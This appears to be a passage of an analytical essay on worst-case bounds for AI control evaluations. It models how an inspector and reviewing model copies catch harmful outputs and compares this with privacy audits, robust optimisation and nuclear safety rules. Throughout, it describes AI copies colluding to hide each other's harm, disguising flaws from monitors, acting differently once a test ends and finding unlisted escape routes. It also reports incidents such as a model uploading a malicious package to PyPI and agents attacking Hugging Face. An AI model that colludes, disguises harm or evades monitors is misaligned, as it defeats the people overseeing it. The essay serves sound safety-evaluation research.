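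The gap between tested and certified results is wider for larger problems. The standard test on CIFAR-10 lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, which is barely visible. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the strongest tested results of its time, and *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a strong certified one.

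| Network | Kind of result | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy against attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | Tested | about 94% | about 74% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Certified | about 55% | about 40% |

The 74% and 40% come from different networks, so the 34-point gap between them doesn't measure slack. Zhang and colleagues built the network with the 40% figure so that its output can change only slowly as the picture changes. This makes a proof possible, but it also makes the network worse at recognising ordinary pictures. Most of the loss in accuracy is present even without an attack, in the drop from 94% to 55%. The proof guarantees that no future attack within the pixel limit can reduce the 40%, whereas the 74% would fall if someone found a better attack.

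### An attacker with a definition

Both kinds of bound hold as attacks improve because they don't depend on the attacker's method. In differential privacy, once training has produced its results, no computation on those results can increase ε, however capable the attacker is. Similarly, a classifier's certificate covers every image within the pixel limit, however the attacker found it.

Worst-case bounds hold as attacks improve because mathematicians can define everything the attacker might do. In differential privacy, the attacker changes one record and observes the output, and in image classification, the attacker changes pixels by a fixed amount. The bounds guarantee much less outside those definitions. For example, the filtered training method with a proved limit of 10 had an audited figure above 27 when the attacker planted hundreds of records. This doesn't contradict the proof, because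 the limit applies to one record at a time.

The batch example is also easy to analyze, since the model decides only which items to make harmful. An AI agent with access to the internet, a company's software and its employees has no comparable list of possible actions. Its evaluator can assume that it makes the best possible choice, but she can calculate the damage only for choices she has described. A proof about which items an inspector opens will hold against a much more capable model, but it won't cover an agent that can change the inspector's records unless the evaluator included that option in the calculation or made it impossible.

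## What a worst-case model can leave out

A pessimistic estimate can still be too low. In the batch example, the three worst-case assumptions give an upper bound of 3.49 units, but they are pessimistic only about how well the attacker chooses among the actions in the evaluator's calculation. If the model can do something the calculation leaves out, or if one of the fixed numbers in the calculation is wrong, the true worst case can be higher.

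### The skills that the assumptions replace

3.49 will still hold even if a later model is much better at finding out about the safeguards, choosing an attack rate and coordinating with its copies. Other skills affect the damage through numbers the evaluator has fixed or actions she hasn't considered.

| Attacker's skill | Assumption that replaces it | Place in the batch example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out about the safeguards | Full knowledge | The model knows d |
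| Deciding when and how often to attack | Best attack rate | The model picks the most damaging m |
| Coordinating with copies | Perfect cooperation | A second copy flags nothing |
| Making harm hard to recognise | None | Fixed in the value of d |
| Making each harmful item more damaging | None | Fixed at one unit per item |
| Finding a route nobody listed | None | Missing |

So far the inspector has recognised every harmful item she opened. Suppose instead that she recognises each one with an independent probability of one half. She still opens one item in ten, but d falls to 0.05 and the worst case rises from 3.49 to about 7.17 units of harm, with 19 or 20 harmful items per batch. The attack rate was already optimal, so assuming a better planner would not have revealed the problem. More than half of the increase occurs even if the attacker doesn't change its plan, since a model that stays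 at nine harmful items per batch now causes 5.67 units of harm.

| Harmful items recognised when opened | d | Most damaging number | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 9 or 10 | 3.49 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 19 or 20 | 7.17 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 49 or 50 | 18.2 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 99 or 100 | 36.6 |
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 100 |

To find out which row applies, the evaluator could have a red team write harmful items, mix them into ordinary work and count how many the inspector recognises. But the upper bound would then depend on the red team again, because the test measures how well the inspector recognises harm that this red team can write, and a more capable model may disguise harm better.

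An average recognition rate can be misleading even if the model is no more skilled than the red team. Suppose the red team plants equal numbers of two kinds of flaw, and the inspector recognises all of one kind and none of the other. The average is 50%, so the evaluator reports a bound of 7.17 units of harm. But the model can put the unrecognised kind in all 100 items and do 100 units of harm. A sound bound must use the lowest recognition rate over every kind of harm the model could write, including kinds the red team never tried.

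### Limits that don't depend on skill

One fix is to assume that the inspector recognises nothing. This bound holds under any disguise, but it brings back the crude ceiling of 100 units, however many items the inspector opens. The evaluator could assume an intermediate recognition rate, such as 20%, but then she needs evidence that no model can push the rate below that.

Another fix is to base the bound on limits that hold no matter how well the model hides its work. If the model may write at most N items, and no item can do more than h units of damage, the total damage is at most N × h. A developer who accepts two units of damage per batch could allow two items that can each do at most one unit, or 100 items that can each do at most 0.02 units.

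N is fairly easy to defend, because counting items takes no judgement about what is in them. It's harder to defend h. The batch example sets it at one unit of damage per item, but a more capable model might write an item that does 50. Two such items would do as much damage as the whole batch in the example. To limit h, the developer has to restrict what an item can affect. She can use permissions, which determine the data and systems a program may use, or physical separation, such as running the program on a machine with no network connection.

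These limits may not hold against a system more capable than its designers. Permissions depend on software, which may have flaws that nobody on the design team can find. Barnett and Thiergart warn that AI systems may become superhuman in fields that would let them subvert security measures. Physical separation depends less on clever design, but the system's work has to leave the isolated machine to be useful, and separation doesn't limit its effects after that.

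Some recent failures happened simply because the safeguard wasn't there. In one of several cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The model repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, although there was clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make this clearer, the model still took offensive actions, so its own caution did not make up for the missing safeguard. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that, by the company's own account, the earliest incident was in April and went undetected for roughly three months.

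Anthropic also ran exchanges with contractors for eleven months while filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 isolated from one another. An evaluator who relies on such a limit therefore has to keep checking that it is in place.

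### Routes that nobody listed

The product N × h covers only damage done through the items. When access is broader, the evaluator has to list the other ways the agent could do harm, and the list may be incomplete.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 lists eight routes by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, including undermining safety research, planting hidden flaws in code to help later models, and escaping the company's control. Part of the report's argument is that this threat modelling is sufficient. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the list plausible but denies that ruling out these eight routes rules out everything else. Developers design safeguards with the listed routes in mind, so the safeguards' success against those routes is poor evidence that they would work against unexpected ones. That success would be better evidence if nobody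 had thought in advance about how to handle the eight routes, as with a held-out test set.

An omission can easily outweigh everything in the calculation. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that the model has an unlisted route that would do 1,000 units of damage per batch. Her estimate of the worst case becomes

0.99 × 3.49 + 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 13.5.

Even if she reduced the damage through the items to zero, 10 units would remain. The 1% is also only her opinion, so 13.5 isn't an upper bound in the sense that 3.49 was meant to be.

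An evaluator can get some evidence of whether a list of routes is complete by asking two teams to list routes separately. Suppose each team lists eight, and four routes appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's routes. If it also found half of all routes, the total is 16. The two lists contain 12 different routes, so about four are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting the marked ones in a second catch.

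The estimate is too low if both teams tend to think of the same routes. This seems likely, since the students who separately wrote the missile-defence programs often made the same mistakes. The estimate also can't include routes that no person would think of. Barnett and Thiergart point out that AI systems learn from different data and in different ways than people. For example, a language model that was also trained on genomic data might notice biological threats that humans miss.

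Removing a route from the list because the model failed a test of the necessary skills is also risky. According to Barnett and Thiergart, a system that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might still acquire the missing skills from material it reads while working. The evaluator's bound may then become wrong without any further training of the model.

Anthropic's threat model also covers only intentional harm and leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes. Thezvi objects that most of the harm in the OpenAI incident was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. A maximum over actions doesn't need this restriction. Nine harmful items do the same damage whether the model wrote them out of malice or carelessness, so 3.49 covers both cases. The evaluator loses this advantage if she removes actions from her list because she doubts the model would want to take them.

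### A proved guarantee that an audit refuted

In private machine learning, people have found several guarantees that were wrong despite having proofs. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited a training method called backpropagation clipping. Its developers had released code that trained a network to 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with a claimed ε of 0.21, about 30 times better than the state of the art.

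If ε really were 0.21, an attack could flag models trained with a particular record at most about 1.23 times as often as models trained without it, ignoring the tiny allowance δ. Tramèr and colleagues took one picture of a digit, gave it a wrong label and drew a checkerboard pattern in the corner. They trained 100,000 models with this picture and 100,000 without it. Their attack flagged a model if its error on the picture was below a threshold they had chosen in advance, using other models. It flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the picture and 174 of the others, a ratio of about 28.

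After a very cautious correction for chance, the two rates were at least 4.491% and at most 0.274%. The true ε therefore had to be at least

ln[(0.04491 − 0.00001)/0.00274] ≈ 2.79,

more than 13 times the claimed value. The chance of an error in this conclusion was below one in ten billion. So many models weren't necessary, either. About 1,000 would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence, and training them would have taken roughly eight hours on one graphics processor.

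The cause was a mistake in the code. Like DP-SGD, the method shortens each example's contribution to a set limit and adds noise in proportion to that limit. The training code averaged the error over a batch of 4,096 examples, so each contribution was divided by 4,096 before the code shortened it. But the programmers divided the limit by 4,096 again when they calculated the noise, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and began to correct the code. With the right amount of noise, the network was much less accurate.

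No assumption about the attacker could have prevented this. The proof already assumed a very well-informed attacker, but it applied to an algorithm that adds more noise than the code did. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier cases of very similar mistakes.

A guarantee can also fail when the proof and the code are both correct but the proof covers a different procedure from the one the code runs. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) examines a common shortcut in private training. The usual proof assumes that each record has an independent chance of entering each batch. Many developers instead shuffle the data and divide it into equal-sized batches, because this is faster, but still report the guarantee for independent sampling.

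In one experiment with a claimed ε of 1, Annamalai and colleagues measured 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000. Only the second result is consistent with the claim. The measured leakage often exceeded the claimed value only when batches were small and attackers were fairly powerful, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for every batch size and attacker. With two variations on shuffling, the leakage was up to ten times the claimed value.

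In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) audited 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations. One function removed extreme values from the data but then did its calculation on the original data. In another library, a permitted setting reduced the noise to zero. The researchers stopped at the first bug in each program, so there may be more. They found no violations in several other widely used tools, so careful implementation is evidently possible.

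### What one successful attack can show

Tramèr and colleagues note that failing to refute the claim with their chosen picture would not have confirmed it. Similarly, a red team doesn't confirm a worst-case bound by failing to find an attack that exceeds it.

*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2026) gives an extreme example. To avoid training thousands of models, some auditors use a single training run. For each of many records, they randomly choose one of two versions to include, then guess from the output which versions went in. Suppose a program publishes its entire dataset with probability 1% and otherwise publishes nothing. No finite ε describes it, so it offers no privacy under the definition of differential privacy. But because the output is usually empty, even the best one-run auditor guesses correctly only 50.5% of the time on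 average, barely better than chance.

A successful attack, by contrast, can refute a bound, although one bad outcome may not be enough. The bound of 3.49 applies to average damage. Even if it is correct, a batch with nine harmful items gets through 39% of the time and does nine units of damage each time. To refute the bound, the red team has to show that the average damage is higher than 3.49.

Suppose the evaluator claims a bound of 3.49 units per batch because she thinks d is 0.1, but the inspector recognises only half of the harmful items she opens, so d is really 0.05. The red team puts 20 harmful items in each of 30 batches. About 11 batches should get through, compared with three or four if d were 0.1. If 11 do, the average damage is 7.3 units per batch, and the chance of seeing at least 11 if d were 0.1 is about 1 in 2,000. The evaluator has to withdraw her bound. She can't replace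 it with 7.3, because a better disguise might do more damage. She has to find the false assumption and redo the calculation.

A claim that something can never happen is easier to refute, because one counterexample is enough. For example, a single internet connection shows that a supposedly isolated machine isn't isolated.

In either case, the attack has to stay within the assumptions behind the bound. An attack that relied on knowing the inspector's draw in advance would not refute the bound, because the calculation assumes the draw is secret. The evaluator would learn something important from it only if the real model could also get access to the draw in advance.

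This also suggests that the red team should try to write harmful items that the inspector doesn't recognise, test how much damage one item can do, and look for routes to harm that aren't on the evaluator's list. The team doesn't need to search for the most damaging attack rate, because the evaluator can calculate that.

### Assumptions that other people can check

Worst-case models can be wrong in many ways, but the best argument for preferring one to a red team's report is that an evaluator can write down her assumptions and let other people examine them one at a time. A red team can't list its blind spots, because it doesn't know what they are. In an earlier paper, Barnett and Thiergart argued that evaluators should state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, partly for this reason.

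The privacy cases support this argument. Tramèr and colleagues show that a simple check would have exposed the bug in backpropagation clipping. If one example can change the gradient by at most s, a batch of B examples can't produce a gradient longer than B × s, but the released code exceeded this limit. The check requires only an ordinary run of the program, with no attack or additional trained models. Tramèr and colleagues also praise the developers for publishing their code, which made the analysis much easier.

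Cebere and colleagues automate the same idea. Their tool runs a program on two datasets that differ in one record, using the same random noise both times, and compares the actual change at each step with the maximum the programmer declared. When the change is too large, the programmer knows which step to fix, whereas an attack on the finished program would show only that it had a flaw somewhere.

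Outsiders can examine an argument about an AI model in a similar way. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reconstructs Anthropic's case that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, then concludes that the February 2026 report doesn't adequately support it. The reviewers had access to non-public material that outside readers would lack.

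Writing assumptions down also shows how much depends on each one. Thezvi notes that in its August report, Anthropic says many of its claims depend on one premise, that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Readers can then work out which conclusions would lose support if that premise were false.

The assumption that the list of actions is complete is much harder to check, because a reviewer can examine every item without noticing what is missing. The developer also has to act on what reviewers find. Thezvi complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points in its report but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

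## What the assumptions cost in usefulness

When an evaluator assumes a stronger attacker, her estimate of the risk goes up, and the developer has to add safeguards to bring it back under the limit. Those safeguards take people's time or restrict what the model may do. The cost of the assumptions is the useful work the developer loses because her safeguards have to satisfy the pessimistic estimate instead of the realistic one. If W(x) is the model's usefulness under safeguards x, and L is the damage the developer accepts, then

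cost = (largest W(x) with realistic risk ≤ L) − (largest W(x) with worst-case risk ≤ L).

If the pessimistic estimate is always higher than the realistic one, using it can't make the system more useful, because any safeguards that satisfy it also satisfy the realistic estimate. With private training and certified classifiers, the developer loses accuracy, but in the batch example she mostly spends more hours reading.

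### How much people have to read

Suppose the developer now accepts only one unit of damage per batch. As before, a second copy of the model reviews every item, and when it tries, it flags 80% of the harmful ones for the inspector. If the copy reviews honestly and its misses are independent, the attacker does best with one harmful item, which does 0.2 units of damage on average. That is well under the limit, so the inspector doesn't have to check items at random.

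Under perfect cooperation, random inspection has to do all the work. At the best attack rate, the worst case is about −1/[e × ln(1 − d)]. Setting this equal to L gives

d = 1 − e^(−1/(eL)).

For L = 1 this is about 0.31, so people have to inspect about 31% of the items. Average damage is then highest with three harmful items, at almost exactly one unit.

If the inspector recognises only half of the harmful items she reads, she has to read twice as many items, about 61% of the total, to keep d the same. In general, the share she has to read is about 0.31 divided by her recognition rate. If that rate is below about 31%, even reading every item isn't enough.

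To convert these shares into hours saved, suppose a person takes an hour to write an item and half an hour to inspect one. Writing a batch by hand then takes 100 hours. The table shows how many of those hours the model saves, ignoring inspection time for flagged items. Every row assumes the best attack rate.

| The reviewing copy | Harmful items the inspector recognises | Items she must inspect at random | Hours saved per batch |
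|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100% | None | 100 |
| Honest | 50% | None | 100 |
| Cooperates on 10% of batches | 100% | 4% | 98 |
| Cooperates on 50% of batches | 100% | 17% | 92 |
| Perfect cooperation | 100% | 31% | 85 |
| Perfect cooperation | 50% | 61% | 69 |
| Perfect cooperation | Below 31% | No share is enough | 0 |

Of the three worst-case assumptions, perfect cooperation reduces usefulness the most, because it makes the cheap reviewer worthless. But the developer can get most of the time back without ruling out cooperation completely. To drop random inspection, she would have to show that the copy cooperates on at most 1% of batches, because without inspection the attacker could make all 100 items harmful in any batch where the copy cooperates. If she inspects 4% of items, she can tolerate cooperation on 10% of batches.

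Assuming that the model attacks at the best possible rate reduces usefulness surprisingly little. Under perfect cooperation, a model that never writes more than one harmful item per batch needs no inspection, because it can't do more than one unit of damage. But if it might write two, people have to inspect 29% of the items. So the developer gains almost nothing by arguing that the model would attack at a less effective rate, unless she can show that it would never write a second harmful item.

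Assuming that the model knows everything about the inspector also reduces usefulness only a little, since a model that knows nothing about the inspector can still put three harmful items in a batch. The loss is much larger if the evaluator also assumes that the model can predict the random draw. The model would then make every uninspected item harmful, and people would have to read 99% of the batch.

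### Several unlikely premises at once

The loss of usefulness from one assumption depends on the others. Halving the inspector's recognition rate loses no usefulness while the copy is honest, because the worst case is still only 0.72 units, but under perfect cooperation the same change doubles the reading.

An evaluator who makes each premise only moderately pessimistic can end up with an estimate far more pessimistic than she intended. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that the copy cooperates and a 5% chance that the inspector recognises only half of the harm. If these are independent, the chance that both are true is 1 in 400. A developer who inspects 61% of items to cover both is preparing for a case 20 times less likely than cooperation alone, which requires inspecting only 31%. With three independent premises at 5% each, the joint probability is 1 in 8,000, and with five it is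 about 1 in 3.2 million.

This argument for a discount assumes that the two premises are independent. By the Fréchet bound, two premises that each have a 5% probability can both be true as much as 5% of the time, and they will be if they have a common cause. A capable model with a harmful aim could be such a cause, because it would both stay silent when reviewing its copy's work and disguise the harm it writes. The evaluator should then estimate the probability of such a model, which may be 5% rather than 1 in 400.

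*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) distinguishes intentional cyberattacks on banks that use AI agents from accidental failures. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names, treat a faulty software update as a common shock whose timing nobody controls. In an intentional attack, the attacker chooses values that would otherwise be left to chance, so the probability of a combination arising by chance becomes a poor guide to how often it will occur.

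Even with an adversarial model, an evaluator can average over a source of bad luck, but only if the model can neither cause it nor observe it. Suppose people inspect 31% of items, and the inspector is tired one day in twenty and then recognises only half of the harm. If the model can't tell which days these are, the worst case rises only from 1 unit of harm to about 1.04. But if it can tell, and plans to attack just once, it can wait for a tired day and do about 2.2 units of harm.

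### Limiting how much goes wrong

Robust optimisation is a branch of mathematics for making plans when some of the numbers are uncertain. In *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008) describe the general problem. The planner chooses a decision x that minimises a cost f₀(x), subject to

f(x, u) ≤ 0 for every u in U.

Here u stands for the uncertain numbers, and the uncertainty set U contains all the values the planner wants to be safe against. In the batch example, x would be the inspection rate and U would be the set of attacks the evaluator's assumptions allow.

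The earliest version, published by Soyster in 1973, protects against every uncertain number taking its worst value at once. Bertsimas and Sim later introduced a budget, written Γ (gamma), for how many numbers may do so. Suppose a constraint has n uncertain coefficients, with expected values aⱼ and largest deviations âⱼ. The plan must then satisfy

Σ aⱼxⱼ + (largest total of âⱼ|xⱼ| over any Γ coefficients) ≤ b.

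With Γ = 0 the planner trusts her expected values, and with Γ = n she is back to Soyster's full worst case. If z(Γ) is the lowest cost of a plan that meets the constraint, the price of robustness is

z(Γ) − z(0).

*A Certifying MCKP Framework for Γ-Robust Discrete Pricing* (2026) applies the same idea to pricing many products, where Γ is the number of products whose demand may reach its worst level at once.

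Bertsimas and Sim also proved a limit on how often such a plan can fail. If the coefficients vary independently and symmetrically around their expected values, the probability of breaking the constraint is at most

e^(−Γ²/(2n)).

For 100 coefficients and Γ = 30, the plan fails at most about 1.1% of the time, so the planner gets strong protection without preparing for all 100 to go wrong. The guarantee is much weaker when there are few coefficients. With five uncertain premises and Γ = 3, the plan could still fail up to 41% of the time. An AI evaluation usually depends on a handful of important premises, so it would gain little from this guarantee even if the premises were independent.

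Jiang, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Robust Dispatch of Combined Heat and Power Systems*, measured how much different budgets save. They planned a day's operation of a simulated electricity and heat network with uncertain solar output and demand. Each plan had to keep batteries, heat stores and other equipment within their limits. They then tested each plan on a million random samples from the forecast ranges.

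| Protection | Expected cost | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full worst case | $65,265 | None, by design |
| Γ = 10 | $64,362 | 3.5% |
| Γ = 2 | $63,322 | 16.5% |

Moving from the full worst case to Γ = 10 saves $903, or 1.4%, and moving to Γ = 2 saves $1,943, or about 3%. Full protection looks fairly cheap here, although an operator who can tolerate an occasional violation might still prefer the saving. The violation rates apply only when nobody controls the weather or demand, because an adversary who did would cause a violation whenever the plan allowed one.

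The planner's best estimate may also be less reliable than it looks, which strengthens the case for robustness. Bertsimas and colleagues compared investment portfolios built from 300 months of past returns. The portfolios optimized for those exact returns did slightly better than the robust ones. But when the researchers randomly changed each return by up to 2%, at least one robust method beat the optimized portfolio in every comparison. The portfolios chosen with a budget Γ had looked rather conservative before the changes, but were the least affected by them.

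### A budget for an adversary

Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng (2026) describe Γ in *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* as the budget of an adversary who raises some of the numbers up to their limits. The limit on the number of traitors in a Byzantine system is the same kind of budget.

Suppose three reviewing models each flag 80% of harmful items and make independent mistakes. If at most two of them cooperate with the author, the remaining one keeps the worst case at 0.2 units, and people don't have to inspect anything at random. If all three might cooperate, people have to inspect 31% of items at random. To avoid this inspection, the developer needs good evidence that at least one reviewer won't cooperate with the author, which is hard to get if all three are copies of the author.

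The budget Γ should ideally come from data. Fairbrother and colleagues write that after more than 20 years of research, researchers still largely don't know how to build budgeted sets from data in a principled way. Their proposed method starts from a list of observed scenarios and guarantees that the resulting plan costs at most a known multiple of the best possible one (1.56 in a small example). An evaluator of a new AI model has no comparable list of past attacks by that model.

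The guarantee also applies only within the uncertainty set. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) lists among the field's basic assumptions that the planner is responsible for the consequences only when the actual numbers lie inside the set she specified. Within the set, the basic method allows no constraint violations.

Gorissen and colleagues also describe two ways to lose less usefulness without weakening the worst-case guarantee. One is to solve for the worst case first, then look for improvements in ordinary cases. For example, a developer who assumes perfect cooperation might switch off the reviewing copy because it doesn't lower her worst-case figure. But if people inspect 31% of items anyway and the copy is honest, keeping it lowers the damage from 1 unit to about 0.14.

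The other is to leave some decisions until more information arrives, as a factory manager does when setting next month's production after seeing this month's sales. The inspector already does this when she withdraws a whole batch after finding a harmful item. If she could remove only the items she found, people would have to inspect 99% of the batch instead of 31%. This flexibility is less useful when the attacker controls the new information. If a developer inspects less after a hundred clean batches, a model that waits until then to attack is less likely to be caught.

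### Charging the attacker for difficult attacks

Instead of forbidding unlikely attacks, an evaluator can allow every attack but subtract a penalty for the difficult ones. If c(p) is the cost of attack policy p to the attacker, she maximises

D(p) − λc(p),

where a larger λ makes costly attacks count for less. This avoids the sharp edge of a budget, where an attack just inside counts fully and one just outside doesn't count at all.

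A version of this idea applies the penalty to probabilities. The evaluator starts with a baseline forecast P of the damage X and lets an imaginary adversary replace it with a worse forecast Q. The adversary pays a penalty, K(Q, P)/θ, that grows with the distance between the two forecasts. When K is relative entropy, a standard measure of that distance, the worst case has a simple form:

max over Q of [E_Q(X) − K(Q, P)/θ] = (1/θ) ln E_P(e^(θX)).

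The right-hand side is the entropic risk measure, and Nagaraj and Lee prove a corresponding result for harm that develops over time. Suppose the baseline forecast is a 1% chance of 100 units of damage and a 99% chance of none. The average is 1 unit and the full worst case is 100. The penalised figure is 1.7 units at θ = 0.01, 18 at θ = 0.05 and 54 at θ = 0.1. The evaluator can get almost any answer between 1 and 100 by changing θ, so she needs an independent reason for the value she chooses.

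The penalised figure can be too low, as can a bound that assumes discovery deters the model. In the batch with no reviewing copy and d = 0.1, suppose the evaluator subtracts 0.3 units for the effort each harmful item takes. The penalised maximum is then 1.45 units, at five harmful items. But those five items do 2.95 units of damage on average, and a model that isn't deterred by effort can do 3.49. To keep her bound sound, the evaluator has to treat effort as a limit the model can't exceed, such as a cap on computing time, and report the full damage of every attack within that limit.

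Costs can also stop mattering as the number of copies grows. Nagaraj and Lee consider an attacker whose gain is proportional to the number of agents sharing a model, but whose cost is fixed. An attack that costs 50 units to devise and gains one unit per agent would lose 30 units against 20 agents but net 950 against 1,000. A penalty that seemed reasonable in a small trial could therefore be far too high after full deployment.

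### How nuclear regulators relaxed a worst case

US nuclear regulators once required a set of pessimistic assumptions and later replaced some of that pessimism with measurement. Operators must show by calculation that if a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its coolant, an emergency system would cool the core before the metal cladding around the fuel overheats. For years they had to follow Appendix K, a list of conservative methods in the federal rules. For example, they had to assume that the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power, to allow for instrument error (NRC, 1999).

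Research gradually showed that these methods were very pessimistic. In the 1980s the NRC told its commissioners that it would let companies use statistical analysis to relax any conservative assumptions the rule didn't require, and it then changed the rule itself. According to the notice in the Federal Register (1988), cladding temperatures in a real accident would be much lower than Appendix K calculations predicted. The old rule restricted some reactors unnecessarily and raised the cost of electricity. It could also lead to worse cooling systems and operating procedures, because engineers were designing for an unrealistic accident.

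Since then, operators have been able to use a best estimate, meaning a realistic calculation. The current rule in the online US Code of Federal Regulations requires them to compare the calculation with experimental data, estimate its uncertainty, and show a high probability that the reactor would stay within its limits. The regulator still demands a margin, but its size now depends on how much the operator knows. Operators could also keep using Appendix K, and a later NRC notice still lists both options.

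Many operators wanted to run their reactors at higher power. One commissioner worried that the change would allow a 5 to 10% increase in the radioactive material that a meltdown could release. NRC staff concluded that the extra risk from a 5% power increase was negligible.

A smaller gain came from better measurement alone. The operator of the Comanche Peak plant in Texas proposed a more accurate flow instrument that would reduce the uncertainty in measured power from the assumed 2% to about 1%. According to the NRC (1998), an exemption from the 102% assumption would let the plant produce about 1% more power without redoing its safety analysis. The new instrument removed part of the reason for the old assumption, so the operator didn't have to argue that the assumption was unreasonable.

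Relaxing one assumption at a time can still be risky, since its margin may be compensating for a mistake elsewhere. The NRC's *Revision of Appendix K, "ECCS Evaluation Models," to 10 CFR Part 50* includes a letter in which the agency's advisory committee expressed concern that the staff were considering the 102% assumption only in the context of Appendix K. The committee also wanted more exact, quantitative definitions of words such as "conservative" and "margin".

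### The knowledge behind a best estimate

The NRC could make this change because it had a great deal of evidence. The Federal Register notice calls the amount of research behind the new rule unprecedented, and outside experts reviewed much of it while it was under way. NRC regulatory guidance lists the models, data and methods for estimating uncertainty its staff consider acceptable. The NRC also had twenty years of experience checking companies' calculations with its own methods. But the method for estimating uncertainty was new, and some reviewers doubted that anyone could demonstrate it completely.

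The new rule also required operators to report large errors in their calculations promptly, including errors that had made the results too pessimistic, because the NRC thought that a major error in either direction raised questions about the whole model. If there were several errors, operators had to add up their sizes without letting them cancel. Otherwise, two large errors in opposite directions could have escaped prompt reporting because they left the predicted temperature almost unchanged.

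Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that AI alignment lacks the records of past failures, the well-defined ways of failing and the stable behaviour over time that a numerical safety target would need. Navaie adds that no finite set of tests can fully establish that a general-purpose system is safe. Independent checking also seems rare. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim, but the sample was small and coded by one person, so the result is only suggestive.

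Some quantities in the batch example can be measured, like the flow through a pipe at Comanche Peak. A developer can record how many items people inspect and test how well they recognise known kinds of harm. If training raised the inspector's recognition rate from 50% to 75%, the share she has to read under perfect cooperation would fall from 61% to 41%. The measured rate may not hold for harm that a more capable model disguises better.

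Evaluators know far less about cooperation, which has the largest effect on how much usefulness the assumptions sacrifice. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face suggests a cooperation rate of 6%, 58% or 90%, depending on which agents an evaluator counts. If evaluators used these rates as best estimates, people would have to inspect about 2%, 19% or 28% of items, respectively. More experiments may not narrow this range, because a model that recognises a test may cooperate only after the test is over. Nuclear engineers could narrow a similar range with more experiments, because cooling water behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

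## How AI evaluations combine assumptions with red teams

Evaluators can't measure cooperation or disguise the way engineers measured a loss of coolant, but few assume the full worst case. In practice, they assume the attacker has some abilities and test the others. The table lists four ways of doing this and the kind of result each gives.

| Practice | Assumed | Still tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
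| Giving the red team extra affordances | Access, money, time | How well the red team uses them | Lower bound for an attacker with those affordances |
| Putting the red team's result into a conservative risk model | How attackers behave, and sometimes that the safeguards fail | How long the red team needs | Upper bound, if the red team is better than the attackers |
| Treating a model as above a danger threshold | The model's capability level | The safeguards, and whether the model has reached the next threshold | Upper bound on the level, up to the next threshold |
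| Writing a risk report | A few premises | Most premises | Best estimate |

### An attacker with OpenAI's resources

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and train it further. A developer can do very little about such a model after release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that earlier evaluations of open-weight models measured how often the released version refused harmful requests, even though a determined attacker would change the model first.

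Before the release, the researchers took the role of that attacker. They made versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests and trained them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed the attacker had technical experts, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

They compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. On four internal biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one and below it on the other three. On four outside tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss never scored above o3, and in the hardest exercises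 every model scored zero without hints. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The study's title refers to a worst case, but its result is a lower bound on what an attacker could get out of the model. Someone with better data or tools might get more, and the researchers list several reasons why they may have fallen short, including small training sets and simple tools. Because the weights are public, a well-funded attacker could do what OpenAI did, so the lower bound applies to the true worst case. If an evaluator gives the red team something no real attacker could get, the result is a lower bound only for a hypothetical attacker who also has it.

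The argument for release was that the retrained gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, which was below High. A conclusive argument would have to show that gpt-oss would stay below High even after the best possible retraining, but the study shows this only for OpenAI's own attempt. The result still seems fairly reassuring, because the researchers used OpenAI's most effective internal methods and few attackers could have done better at the time. It becomes less reassuring as methods improve, because nobody can recall the weights.

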